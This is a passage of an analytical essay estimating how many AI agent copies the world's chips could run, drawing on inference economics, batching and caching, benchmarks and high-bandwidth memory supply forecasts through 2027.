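Nobody in Korba's experiment thought 4,000 separate words in a minute. Inner speech can be faster than ordinary speech because it leaves a lot out. *A Cognitive Neuroscience View of Inner Language* traces this idea to the French writer Victor Egger in 1881, and describes inner language as condensed in its sounds, vocabulary and grammar. If a language model has to write out the steps that a person leaves out, the full account may be the fairer comparison. It happens to give about the same number of workers as METR's tasks, but one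 experiment on short verbal problems is weak evidence for that number.

People also don't think in words all the time. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gave volunteers beepers that went off at random and asked what had been in their minds at that moment. According to Popular Science's *Not everyone has an internal monologue*, only about a quarter of the samples involved inner speech. The others included images, emotions and sensations. If people thought in words for just a quarter of the working day, at 380 words a minute, OpenAI's tokens would equal the words thought by more than 300 million people. But an engineer who pictures how a part fits into a machine is working too, and there is no accepted way to convert that picture into tokens.

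### Ten bits a second

Measuring information in bits lets us compare people with machines without assuming that people think in words. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements from most of a century and found that people take in or act on information at only about 10 bits a second.

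Their main example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about 1 bit to the text before it, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second. Other activities give similar results. Someone solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded must first memorise which of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements it is in, which is about 65 bits. One record holder did this in 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds, or 18 bits a second.

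At 1 bit per character, 380 words a minute would be about 32 bits a second, three times the typical figure of 10. That rate may still be possible, since the same survey gives 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech in 17 languages. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) cites an older estimate that puts conscious processing at about 40 bits a second at most. But if people thought at 10 bits a second, they would process only 77,000 tokens in a working day, and Epoch AI's estimate of 80 million workers would rise to about 250 million.

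These figures depend on how much of the text a listener could have predicted. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to estimate how surprising each word in recorded conversations was, given the words before it. It found about 13 bits a second, a third of the figure for 17 languages, which takes less account of context. Bits are therefore a less neutral unit than they seem, because the same person talking at the same speed can have quite different information rates depending on how much context the estimate includes.

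A bigger problem with using 10 bits a second to count workers is that the figure doesn't measure the thinking behind each choice. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that it measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can remove each second. A programmer might think for ten minutes and then change one character, so very little information reaches the keyboard. A model doing the same job might write thousands of tokens of reasoning first, and OpenAI's chips would have to produce all of them.

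The figure also doesn't measure how much computation the brain does. Zheng and Meister say a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person. They say nobody has explained why the brain needs billions of neurons to produce so little.

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit applies only to deliberate thought. They say unconscious control of movement uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of the information. Sauerbrei still called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Their objection matters little for a count of software engineers, but it would matter a great deal for a count of AI dancers or plumbers, whose work can't sensibly be measured in tokens.

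### Running a model on the computers that trained it

Before anyone had good estimates of how many chips each developer used, forecasters often assumed, as Davidson did, that a model would run on the computers that had trained it.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training text. The model first predicts the token, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter, just as it does when someone uses the finished model. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more. So:

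training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

running compute = 2 × parameters × generated tokens

In the time it took to train the model, the same computers could therefore generate three times as many tokens as the model trained on. The number of parameters cancels out, so it makes no difference to the result whether the model is large or small. Dividing by time and by the speed of one copy gives the population:

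copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (seconds of training × tokens per second per copy)

Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. The same computers could then generate 45 trillion tokens in 100 days, or about 5.2 million a second. If each copy of the model generates 10 tokens a second, the computers could run about 520,000 copies at once, day and night.

Utilization is usually lower in inference than in training. If it fell to a quarter of its training level, only 130,000 copies could run. Also, the rule of 6 describes training on existing text, but developers now use part of their computing power to have models practise tasks and learn from the results.

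The estimate depends just as much on the speed of 10 tokens a second, or 36,000 an hour. If each worker needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens an hour, as GPT-5 does on METR's tasks, the 520,000 copies would do the work of only 19,000 to 190,000 people.

Davidson's estimate for GPT-4 follows this pattern. He assumed 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio that DeepMind researchers had found to make the best use of a given amount of training compute (the "Chinchilla" rule). A run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP then implies about 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Three times 10 trillion, spread over 115 days and divided by 10 tokens a second, gives his figure of 300,000 copies. (*Counting AGIs* reports that his formula for training compute used 2 FLOP per parameter per token, but 500 billion parameters only comes out if he used 6.)

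Davidson then assumed that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the model before. He estimated 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. Under the Chinchilla rule, then, training with 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many copies, because each copy takes ten times as much compute to run.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

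Holden Karnofsky made the best-known version of the argument in his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He wanted to show that AI systems no cleverer than people could still be dangerous if there were enough of them. Using Ajeya Cotra's framework, he assumed that the first AI able to do the same intellectual work as a person would arrive around 2036, take 10³⁰ FLOP to train, and run on 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Dividing the training compute by the compute needed to run one copy gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore use the same amount of compute as training took to run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

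The compute used for the training run in the worked example could run only about 143,000 copies for a year, some 2,000 times fewer than Karnofsky's hundreds of millions. The estimates differ because he expected training to take far more compute, relative to running, than it has for actual models. By the 3-to-1 rule, a model running at 10 tokens a second would have to train on about 33 quadrillion tokens to match his ratio. A future system might still need training on that scale, but his estimate shouldn't be read as a forecast for models like today's.

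Aschenbrenner's estimate of 100 million automated AI researchers, in Situational Awareness, relies on prices instead:

1. By 2027 there would be fleets of tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, each costing about $1 an hour.
2. OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, so $1 paid for about 33,000 tokens.
3. The fleet could therefore produce about 1 trillion tokens an hour.
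4. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour, so the fleet would equal about 170 million people, which he rounds to 200 million.
5. Setting aside half the chips for experiments leaves 100 million.

The hardware forecast looks reasonable. Thirty million A100s equal about 10 million H100e. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and would pass 10 million during 2027 if its computing power kept quadrupling each year. Aschenbrenner also assumed that the price per token would stay roughly constant as models improved, since GPT-4 had become cheaper than GPT-3 was at its release.

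His assumption about thinking speed has held up less well. He acknowledged that future models would write more before answering, but thought that 100 tokens a minute already allowed for this. GPT-5 uses 17 to 170 times as many tokens on METR's tasks. At that rate, the half of the fleet left for researchers would do the work of 500,000 to 5 million people. That would still be many times the staff of any AI laboratory, so his argument that AI workers could speed up research doesn't require 100 million of them.

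Aschenbrenner also suggested running fewer copies faster, with 1 million each working at about 100 times human speed. He based this on a calculation by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, in which a single copy running *k*² times faster replaces *k*³ copies. If *k* is 5, one copy that is 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies, and total output falls to a fifth. But Aschenbrenner's 1 million copies would do as much work as the original 100 million researchers, without this loss. The mistake seems to come from treating the 100 million as copies that each already work at five times human speed, when the figure was calculated at human speed.

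### Three assumptions about the cost of a token

*Counting AGIs* (2024) compared several of these methods using the same hardware forecasts. For 2030, it assumed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP lasting 100 days, and that the same computers could then run the model. The number of workers then depends almost entirely on how the compute needed to generate a token changes as training runs grow. The table uses the essay's most demanding standard for a worker, 13.3 tokens a second. The middle row applies Davidson's assumption to the same training run.

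| Compute per token, as training grows | Workers in 2030 |
| --- | --- |
| Rises in proportion to training compute | 7,800 |
| Rises with the square root of training compute | 21 million |
| Stays at GPT-4's level | 6.1 billion |

The lowest figure comes from holding the ratio of training compute to compute per token at its value for GPT-3, about 900 billion to 1. The essay calls this its least appealing method, and the 3-to-1 rule explains why. Under that rule, the ratio is three times the number of training tokens, which was about 300 billion for GPT-3. Keeping the ratio fixed therefore assumes that no future model will train on more text than GPT-3 did. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens already has a ratio 50 times as high.

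The highest figure has the opposite problem. It assumes that a model trained with 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 would need no more computing power per token, and no more tokens to do a person's work. The middle figure is close to the 22 million workers the essay gets by dividing the same computing power by a brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The model behind it would need about 800 trillion tokens of training data, and the figure also assumes that a token from the model is worth as much as a token of human thought. The essay's conclusion ranges from tens of thousands of workers to hundreds of millions, which is nearly the whole span of these figures.

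Dario Amodei still uses the training-run argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run "millions of instances" of it at 10 to 100 times human speed, and that this matches the clusters expected by about 2027. A million instances at ten times a human speed of 10 tokens a second would generate 100 million tokens a second, 19 times the rate in the worked example. To reach that rate with a 100-day training run, a developer would have to train the model on about 290 trillion tokens, spend a similar amount of compute on other kinds of training, or make the model need less compute to run than the 3-to-1 rule implies.

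## How many agents can one chip serve at once?

One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300) can run between four and 170 instances of a large language model at once, each writing 35 tokens a second. The number varies mostly with how much text each instance has to read before it writes. The estimates so far have used a single utilization figure to cover both this reading and the time chips spend waiting for memory.

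### Why peak speed is a poor guide

Suppose an H100 runs a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte. To write a token, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes of weights from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with it. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, so this takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, 140 billion operations, takes only 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's 8-bit peak. The chip therefore writes 48 tokens a second while using 0.3% of its peak FLOP/s, and doubling that peak wouldn't make it faster.

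If 100 users share each fetch in one batch, fetching the weights still takes 21 milliseconds, the arithmetic takes 7, and the chip now writes 4,800 tokens a second. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, describes this with a simple formula, which assumes that the chip can fetch weights and do arithmetic at the same time:

time per token = max(bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth, 2 × parameters × batch size ÷ peak FLOP/s)

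Memory bandwidth is the speed at which the chip reads its memory. As the batch grows, the cost per token falls until the two times are equal. After that, adding users makes everyone wait longer and produces no more text. The best batch size is therefore:

best batch size = bytes per parameter × peak FLOP/s ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

For an H100 this is about 295 users, whatever the size of the model.

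The formula leaves out the memory for each user's KV cache, which stores results for text the model has already processed. Meta's Llama 3 70B needs about 160 kilobytes of cache per token at 8-bit precision. Its weights fill 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes, which leaves room for about 60,000 tokens. That is enough for seven users with 8,000 tokens each, and a batch of seven would use only about 2% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed.

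Operators free up memory for users' text by splitting a model across several chips, which then share one copy of the weights.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model handles each request in two stages. During prefill, it reads the prompt and builds the KV cache. It can process all the prompt's tokens together, using each weight it fetches for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic usually limits speed. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. The chips have to fetch the weights and each user's KV cache again for every new token, so memory bandwidth usually limits speed.

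Epoch AI's article on a possible compute crunch, from May 2026, works through both stages for Kimi K2.6, which was then the most capable open model on its index. The model runs on a rack of 72 GB200s, and each request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. For each stage, Epoch AI uses the same rule as Erdil:

time = max(compute time, memory time)

Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Prefill needs one such reading, while decode needs 1,000, one for each token of the answer. Each request also has a KV cache of about 280 megabytes, which the rack writes once during prefill and reads 1,000 times during decode. For a batch of *B* requests, the times in milliseconds are:

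| Stage | Compute time | Memory time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens | 1 × *B* | 0.9 + 0.0005 × *B* |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens | 0.5 × *B* | 868 + 0.5 × *B* |
| Both | 1.5 × *B* | 869 + 0.5 × *B* |

Prefill leaves the memory mostly idle and decode leaves the arithmetic units mostly idle, so operators can overlap the two, reading prompts for the next batch while writing answers for the current one. With this technique, called chunked prefill, a batch takes as long as the larger of the compute and memory times in the bottom row. With 100 requests, compute takes 150 milliseconds and memory takes 919, so the rack writes 100,000 tokens in 919 milliseconds.

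| Requests at once | Time for the batch | Tokens/s for each request | Tokens/s for the rack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 1.3 s | 770 | 667,000 |
| 5,000 | 7.5 s | 133 | 667,000 |
| 19,000 | 28.5 s | 35 | 667,000 |

Up to about 870 requests, adding users costs the others little, because they share the reading of the weights. Beyond 870, the arithmetic units are fully busy and the rack's total output stops rising. (Epoch AI gives the compute time for decode as 0.3 milliseconds in one place and 0.5 in the final formula. With 0.3, the rack's output would level off at about 770,000 tokens a second, with roughly 1,090 requests.)

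In this example, the rack reaches its arithmetic limit long before its memory is full. Its 13.4 terabytes of memory could hold the KV caches of more than 45,000 such requests. Arithmetic is the tighter limit partly because Kimi K2.6 compresses its KV cache to about 35 kilobytes per token, less than a quarter of what Llama 3 70B needs, but does more arithmetic as a result.

The rack's output levels off at fewer requests when prompts are longer. The model has to relate each token to all the tokens before it, so part of the arithmetic grows with the square of the prompt's length. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, output levels off at only 130 requests. That implies about 8 milliseconds of arithmetic per request, more than five times as much as for a prompt a third as long.

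Speculative decoding can also speed up the writing. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct guess saves the rack one reading of the weights. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode speed for a given batch size but raises total output by only 1.6 to 2 times, because it doesn't help with prefill. It also stops helping once the arithmetic units are fully busy.

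### From theory to a real rack

No real rack reaches these speeds. Epoch AI compared its estimates with 111 test runs of a closely related model, Kimi K2.5, from a benchmark by SemiAnalysis. The estimates fit the test runs best when Epoch assumed that chips achieve 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections lowered the estimate for one GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

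The corrections matter most for small batches. At 30% of peak bandwidth, reading the weights takes 2.9 milliseconds instead of 0.87. Adding the 5-millisecond delay brings the time per token to about 8 milliseconds. Without speculative decoding, a single user would therefore get about 125 tokens a second instead of 1,150.

Epoch AI then applied the corrected model to all 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s in the world at the end of 2025. Dividing the results by the number of chips, and then by the study's minimum speed of 35 tokens a second per user, gives the number of instances on each chip:

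| Prompt and answer, in tokens | Output of all the chips, tokens/s | Output per chip, tokens/s | Instances per chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 5,900 | 170 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 1,800 | 50 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 150 | 4 |

The chips, the model and the writing speed are the same in every row, but the number of instances varies by a factor of 40. An estimate based on 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token *written* would give the same number for every row.

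### Is demand outgrowing supply?

Epoch AI ran these calculations to find out whether the world's chips could keep up with demand for AI. It expects the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4× a year, the same rate it estimates for computing power. Memory bandwidth is growing faster, at 4.1× a year, so computing power should eventually become the limit.

Demand is harder to measure. Google says it processes 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the newsletter Exponential View puts the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Both totals had grown about tenfold in a year.

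Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens would be needed if all software engineers who use AI daily (about 14 million people) used it as heavily as engineers at the largest technology companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which works out to about 1 million written tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough for about 25 million written tokens at Kimi K2.6's prices. At 1 million to 25 million written tokens each per day, the 14 million engineers would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second in total.

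Epoch AI concludes that computing power will probably run short soon if these trends continue, especially for agents that work with long texts. It expects the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

Figures for actual use suggest there is more time before a shortage. Epoch AI compares Exponential View's 5 billion tokens a second with a supply of 6 billion to 20 billion for short and medium prompts. But the 5 billion probably includes the text that models read, while the supply figures cover only what they write. If models read eight tokens for every one they write, only about 560 million of the 5 billion are written, and the chips in the study could supply 36 times as much. With demand growing 10× a year and supply growing 3.4×, that margin would last a little over three years. However, the highest estimate for software engineers, 4 billion tokens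 a second, is already eight times what the chips could supply with 128,000-token prompts. The shortage could therefore have begun already or be several years away, depending on which measure of demand is right.

### Fast copies or many copies

An operator can run many slow instances or fewer fast ones. MLCommons, the consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, published results for both on Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system in November 2026. They appear in Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026):

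| Requests at once | Tokens/s for each request | Total tokens/s | Longest wait for the first token, excluding the slowest 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 160.9 | 804 | 0.2 s |
| 1,536 | 31.9 | 48,929 | 9.2 s |

Going from 5 requests to 1,536 multiplies the number of instances by 307, but each one runs at a fifth of the speed, so total output rises only 61 times. If a person thinks at 10 tokens a second, the five fast instances equal 80 people and the 1,536 slow ones equal about 4,900. Multiplying the fast speed by the larger number of instances would overstate the total about fivefold.

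Erdil's paper looks at how much speed an operator can buy, and at what price. Splitting a model across more chips makes it faster, because each chip has fewer weights to read. But the chips also have to combine their results several times in every layer of the model, and this takes longer as the number of chips grows. In the simplest version of his model that includes these delays:

time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1) + time to read the weights on one chip ÷ chips

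The 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, with four exchanges between chips in each. One H100 needs 21 milliseconds per token. Sixteen working together need 1.3 milliseconds to read the weights and 1.9 to exchange results, or 3.2 in total. With 64 chips, the time rises to 4.8 milliseconds, because the extra chips add more exchange time than they save in reading time. So each model has a maximum speed on a given type of chip, however much the operator spends.

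The table compares two ways of using the same 16 chips. It assumes short texts, so that the KV cache takes up hardly any memory and every batch can have 295 users:

| | 16 chips working separately | 16 chips working together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens/s for each instance | 48 | 310 |
| Instances | 4,700 | 295 |
| Total tokens/s | 226,000 | 91,000 |

When the chips work together, each instance runs about 6.5 times as fast, but the chips produce only 40% as many tokens in total, so each token takes 2.5 times as much chip time. Erdil shows that when the fastest arrangement uses many chips, it always takes about three times the minimum chip time per token.

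Erdil argues that companies don't serve models at much higher speeds because the delays between chips grow until adding more chips no longer helps. Jacob Steinhardt's calculation, which Aschenbrenner used, has no such limit, so an operator could always trade more total output for faster copies.

The model fits the 2024 market fairly well. The fastest provider of Llama 3 70B on Nvidia chips offered about 150 tokens a second, which Erdil puts within a factor of two of the maximum. Amodei's upper figure of 100 times human speed would require about 1,000 tokens a second, three times the maximum in the 16-chip example. Newer chips read memory more than twice as fast as an H100, and speculative decoding raises the limit further, so 1,000 tokens a second may be possible for some models. But the chips would then run far fewer instances than they otherwise could.

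### Agents mostly reread the same text

The estimate of four instances per chip assumes that the chips process all 128,000 tokens of every prompt from scratch, which an agent rarely needs. An agent might read a file, run a test, look at the result and edit some code, sending the model a new request at each step. Each request contains the whole session so far, but only the last few lines are new. If the operator has kept the KV cache, the chips only have to process those lines.

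Counting 2 FLOP per active parameter for every token would overstate the computation nearly sevenfold if 85% of agent tokens come from cached prompts and the other 15% need full processing. Tom's Hardware reported roughly that cached share for OpenRouter. The exact overstatement is somewhat smaller, because the model still does some arithmetic on the cached text each time it writes a token.

The share can be even higher for coding agents. SemiAnalysis recorded 393 of its own staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replayed them on different chips. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that the chips could take more than 95% of the text from the cache. In the tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the median request contained 88,000 tokens of input and the median answer only 413. Someone who saw only the total number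 of tokens could therefore think the model wrote hundreds of times as much as it did.

Caching saves arithmetic but uses memory. Kimi K2.6's cache takes 35 kilobytes per token, so an agent with 262,000 tokens of context needs 9.2 gigabytes. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 terabytes of HBM. The model's weights take up 0.5 terabytes, which leaves room for about 2,200 such agents, or 30 per chip.

Memory bandwidth gives a similar limit. To write one token, a chip has to read the agent's entire 9.2-gigabyte cache. A GB300 reads 8 terabytes a second, enough for about 870 tokens a second, or 25 agents at 35 tokens a second each. At the 30% bandwidth efficiency that Epoch AI measured, this falls to about seven agents, though speculative decoding could raise it to around 20. So with caching, a chip might serve several times as many agents as the earlier estimate of four, even though each agent's context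 is twice as long.

In SemiAnalysis's tests, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips handled 384 coding sessions at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro, or 48 per chip. On average, 91% of the input text was already in the server's HBM, which had room for about 43 million tokens, or 112,000 per session. The tests replayed requests with their original timing, including any pauses while a tool ran, so the sessions weren't all generating text all the time.

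A server with eight B200s could hold 22 million tokens, about half as many as the B300 server, although a B300 has only 50% more memory than a B200. This is probably because the model's weights take up the same amount of memory on both servers. If DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights take up about 0.8 terabytes, the B200 server has roughly 0.7 terabytes left for the agents' text and the B300 server has 1.5. With 196 sessions running, 73% of the input was already in the B200s' HBM, and nearly 20% more was in the server's ordinary memory, which is larger but slower.

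Operators can move waiting agents' caches into this slower memory to keep more sessions open than HBM alone would allow, but only up to a point. When Quilici and colleagues increased the number of sessions on older H200s (H100s with more memory), the delays became unreasonably long.

### Comparing chips by the agents they can serve

Because FLOP/s misses so much of this, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index in November 2026 (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index covers memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic, and measures each chip's capacity to serve agents relative to a GB300.

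The Russian trade-press article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes the workload behind the index, in which each request has 262,000 tokens of text already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. In Epoch AI's model, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200 on this workload. Its 8-bit FLOP/s are only about 2.5 times as high.

The index estimates what the hardware should be able to do and leaves out how well software uses it. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a newer model with 2.8 trillion parameters, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. If other chips fall short by the same proportion, comparisons between them will still be right, but any number of agents calculated from the index would be about double the true figure.

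Li combined the index with chip sales to get the 4.6× growth in the world's capacity to serve agents, compared with 2.6× for 8-bit computing power. The estimate covers the year to the second quarter of 2026 and has a 90% interval of 4.2× to 5.1×. It is higher than both growth rates in the compute-crunch study, 3.4× for computing power and 4.1× for memory bandwidth.

Most of the extra growth came from the switch to Blackwell chips. By mid-2026 they supplied about 73% of the capacity to serve agents but only 50% of the 8-bit computing power. So for the same peak FLOP/s, Blackwell chips could serve about 2.7 times as many agents as other chips.

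That advantage can raise the average only until Blackwell chips have replaced the others. If the whole stock had been Blackwell in mid-2026, the same computing power would have served 46% more agents. The next generation should bring a smaller improvement. Epoch AI's model gives a Vera Rubin chip about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, compared with the eightfold jump from the H200 to the GB300. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is already slower than the 4.6× growth in the total. A forecast that extended the 4.6× rate for several years would probably be far too high.

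Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* measures capacity directly by replaying coding sessions that grow beyond 100,000 tokens. Its main metric is agents per megawatt, because many operators are short of electricity. In the first round, which used DeepSeek V4 Pro, a GB300 rack supported up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as an H200 system, according to Nvidia.

A Blackwell chip draws about 1.4 times as much power as an H100 or H200, so 20 times as many agents per megawatt means nearly 30 times as many per chip, far more than the eightfold difference in the index. Nvidia has an interest in making its newest product look good, and its "up to" figure comes from the comparison that most favoured the GB300. But older chips also run very large models especially poorly. Nvidia reports that on SemiAnalysis's benchmark, the GB300's throughput per megawatt is up to 15 times the H200's for DeepSeek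 V4 Pro and up to 80 times for the larger Kimi K3. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more than all the HBM in a server with eight H200s. Software also accounts for some of the gap, since Quilici and colleagues say developers haven't focused on making Kimi K3 run well on these older chips.

These differences are a problem for any estimate that starts from H100-equivalents. A fleet of H200s and a fleet of GB300s with the same total of H100-equivalents could differ by a factor of three in the number of agents they serve. With Nvidia's best result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the factor would be more than ten.

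## How many agents could the chips shipped through 2027 run?

Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped by the end of 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the best current models, or nearly 2 billion on a cheap open one. AI 2027 forecasts that by then a single company will run about 1 million copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on about 1% of the world's AI chips. The two projections include similar amounts of hardware and differ mainly in how many of the chips run agents and how much of a chip each agent needs.

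### Memory as the limit on chip production

Epoch AI's estimate comes from Jason Li's October 2026 report *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, which Li and Bye summarise. Li starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, because every AI chip needs it and chipmakers have little to spare.

An AI chip also needs a processor die and advanced packaging, which joins the die to the memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's HBM and of the main type of advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor dies. The four companies could have got more dies by outbidding the makers of phones and computers, but there was hardly any HBM or advanced packaging left to buy.

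Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, published in April 2025, identified the same two limits. It projected growth of about 1.65× a year, with factories doubling their output of HBM and packaging each year but losing some of the gain because newer designs are harder to make. Packaging grew faster than that in 2025. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, increased its packaging capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month to 65,000–75,000, or about 1.9×. The memory company Micron put the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, also about 1.9×, although some of that growth could reflect higher prices.

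Memory will probably stay scarce for the whole period. Micron expects shortages of memory and storage to get worse in 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware, though memory makers are giving HBM priority over other products. Dean expects processor dies to become the limit on chip production after 2027, slowing its growth to about 1.25× a year.

Li converts the projected HBM shipments for 2025 to 2027 into GB300-equivalents, the number of Nvidia GB300s that chipmakers could build with that memory. A GB300 carries about 288 gigabytes of HBM, so a billion gigabytes would be enough for about 3.5 million chips. Memory has to reach the packaging plant at least eight weeks before the finished chip ships, so the last two months of HBM deliveries in 2027 will go into chips that ship in 2028.

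Counting chips by their memory overstates how many agents older ones can run. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, about half as much as a GB300. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that on AA-AgentPerf, the Artificial Analysis test, each GB300 ran 57.5 agents and each H200 ran 1.4. Treating an H200 as half a GB300 would therefore overstate its capacity by a factor of about 20 on that test.

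This matters less as Blackwell chips replace H200s. By mid-2026, the newest of them, B300s and GB300s, already supplied about 47% of the world's capacity to serve agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, would have the opposite effect. If a Rubin chip carries about as much memory as a GB300 but serves twice as many agents, a count based on memory will be too low.

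### From chips to agents

Li multiplies the number of GB300-equivalents by the number of continuously running agents that each can serve.

Anyone with the hardware can measure how many agents a chip can run with an open model. Li and Bye apply serving benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro to their central hardware estimate and get about 1.9 billion agents. If the figure they used is close to AA-AgentPerf's 57.5 agents per GB300 for the same model, those agents would need about 33 million GB300-equivalents. At the 48 coding sessions per B300 in SemiAnalysis's tests, they would need about 40 million.

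Chip sales suggest this is about right. Companies sold roughly 13 million H100e in 2025, equal to about 5 million GB300s by arithmetic speed. To reach a three-year total of 33 million GB300s, sales would have to grow about 1.9× a year, the same rate as Micron's estimate for growth in the HBM market.

If 33 to 40 million chips could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents, each chip would run between one and five. That fits the limits for Kimi K2.6, since a GB300 could run about seven agents on that model with very long contexts at realistic memory speeds. It also means that an agent on a leading closed model would use 11 to 58 times as much hardware as one on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

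The number of agents depends on how demanding a service the operator offers. NVIDIA describes three levels in AA-AgentPerf:

| Service level | Tokens/s for each agent | Longest wait for the first token, excluding the slowest 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 10 s |
| 2 | 100 | 5 s |
| 3 | 300 | 3 s |

The figure of 57.5 agents per chip presumably comes from the slowest speed level. An operator who promised 300 tokens a second would serve far fewer agents on each chip.

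### Closed models and the cost of an agent-hour

Developers don't publish the size of their closed models, and outsiders can't run them on their own chips to measure how many agents fit. This is probably the estimate's largest uncertainty. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, shows results for five models, ranging from 30–60 million agents on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The top of the frontier range, 171 million, must therefore come from a model that needs less computing power per agent than Fable 5.

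Epoch AI lists the cost of an agent-hour as the third input to the estimate, after memory supply and serving benchmarks. It can help where benchmarks are missing, because a company that sells an hour of an agent's work for $50 can't spend more than $50 on chips for that hour without losing money. The price therefore sets a maximum on the hardware each agent uses, and a minimum on the number of agents each chip can run. Both limits are loose, because the price also includes the company's profit and the cost of developing the model.

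Li and Bye's revenue estimate implies a similar price. They calculate that if 20% of the computing power served paying customers at current API prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The upper figure is about twice the lower one, as with the 30 to 60 million agents on Fable 5, so the estimate may be for that model. If it is, a fifth of those agents would be 6 to 12 million, and revenue would be about $50 per agent for every hour of the year.

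These revenues look too high for the number of chips. They average between $65,000 and $160,000 per chip each year across all 33 to 40 million GB300-equivalents, even though only a fifth of the chips would be earning anything. Dean put the full cost of owning a B200, a comparable chip, at about $50,000, so the revenue would pay for every chip within four to nine months. In autumn 2026, Anthropic was earning much less relative to its computing costs, about $1.60 for every dollar it spent. Its revenue was running at about $65 billion a year according to Stewart, and its spending on computing at close to $40 billion a year according to Epoch AI's *Publications*.

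At current prices, companies probably couldn't sell enough agent work to use all these chips. Li and Bye calculate that if the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. At $50 an hour, $1 trillion would pay for only about 2.3 million agents running nonstop. Prices would have to fall a lot, or demand would have to grow much faster, before customers used tens of millions of agents.

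### Training, delays and idle time

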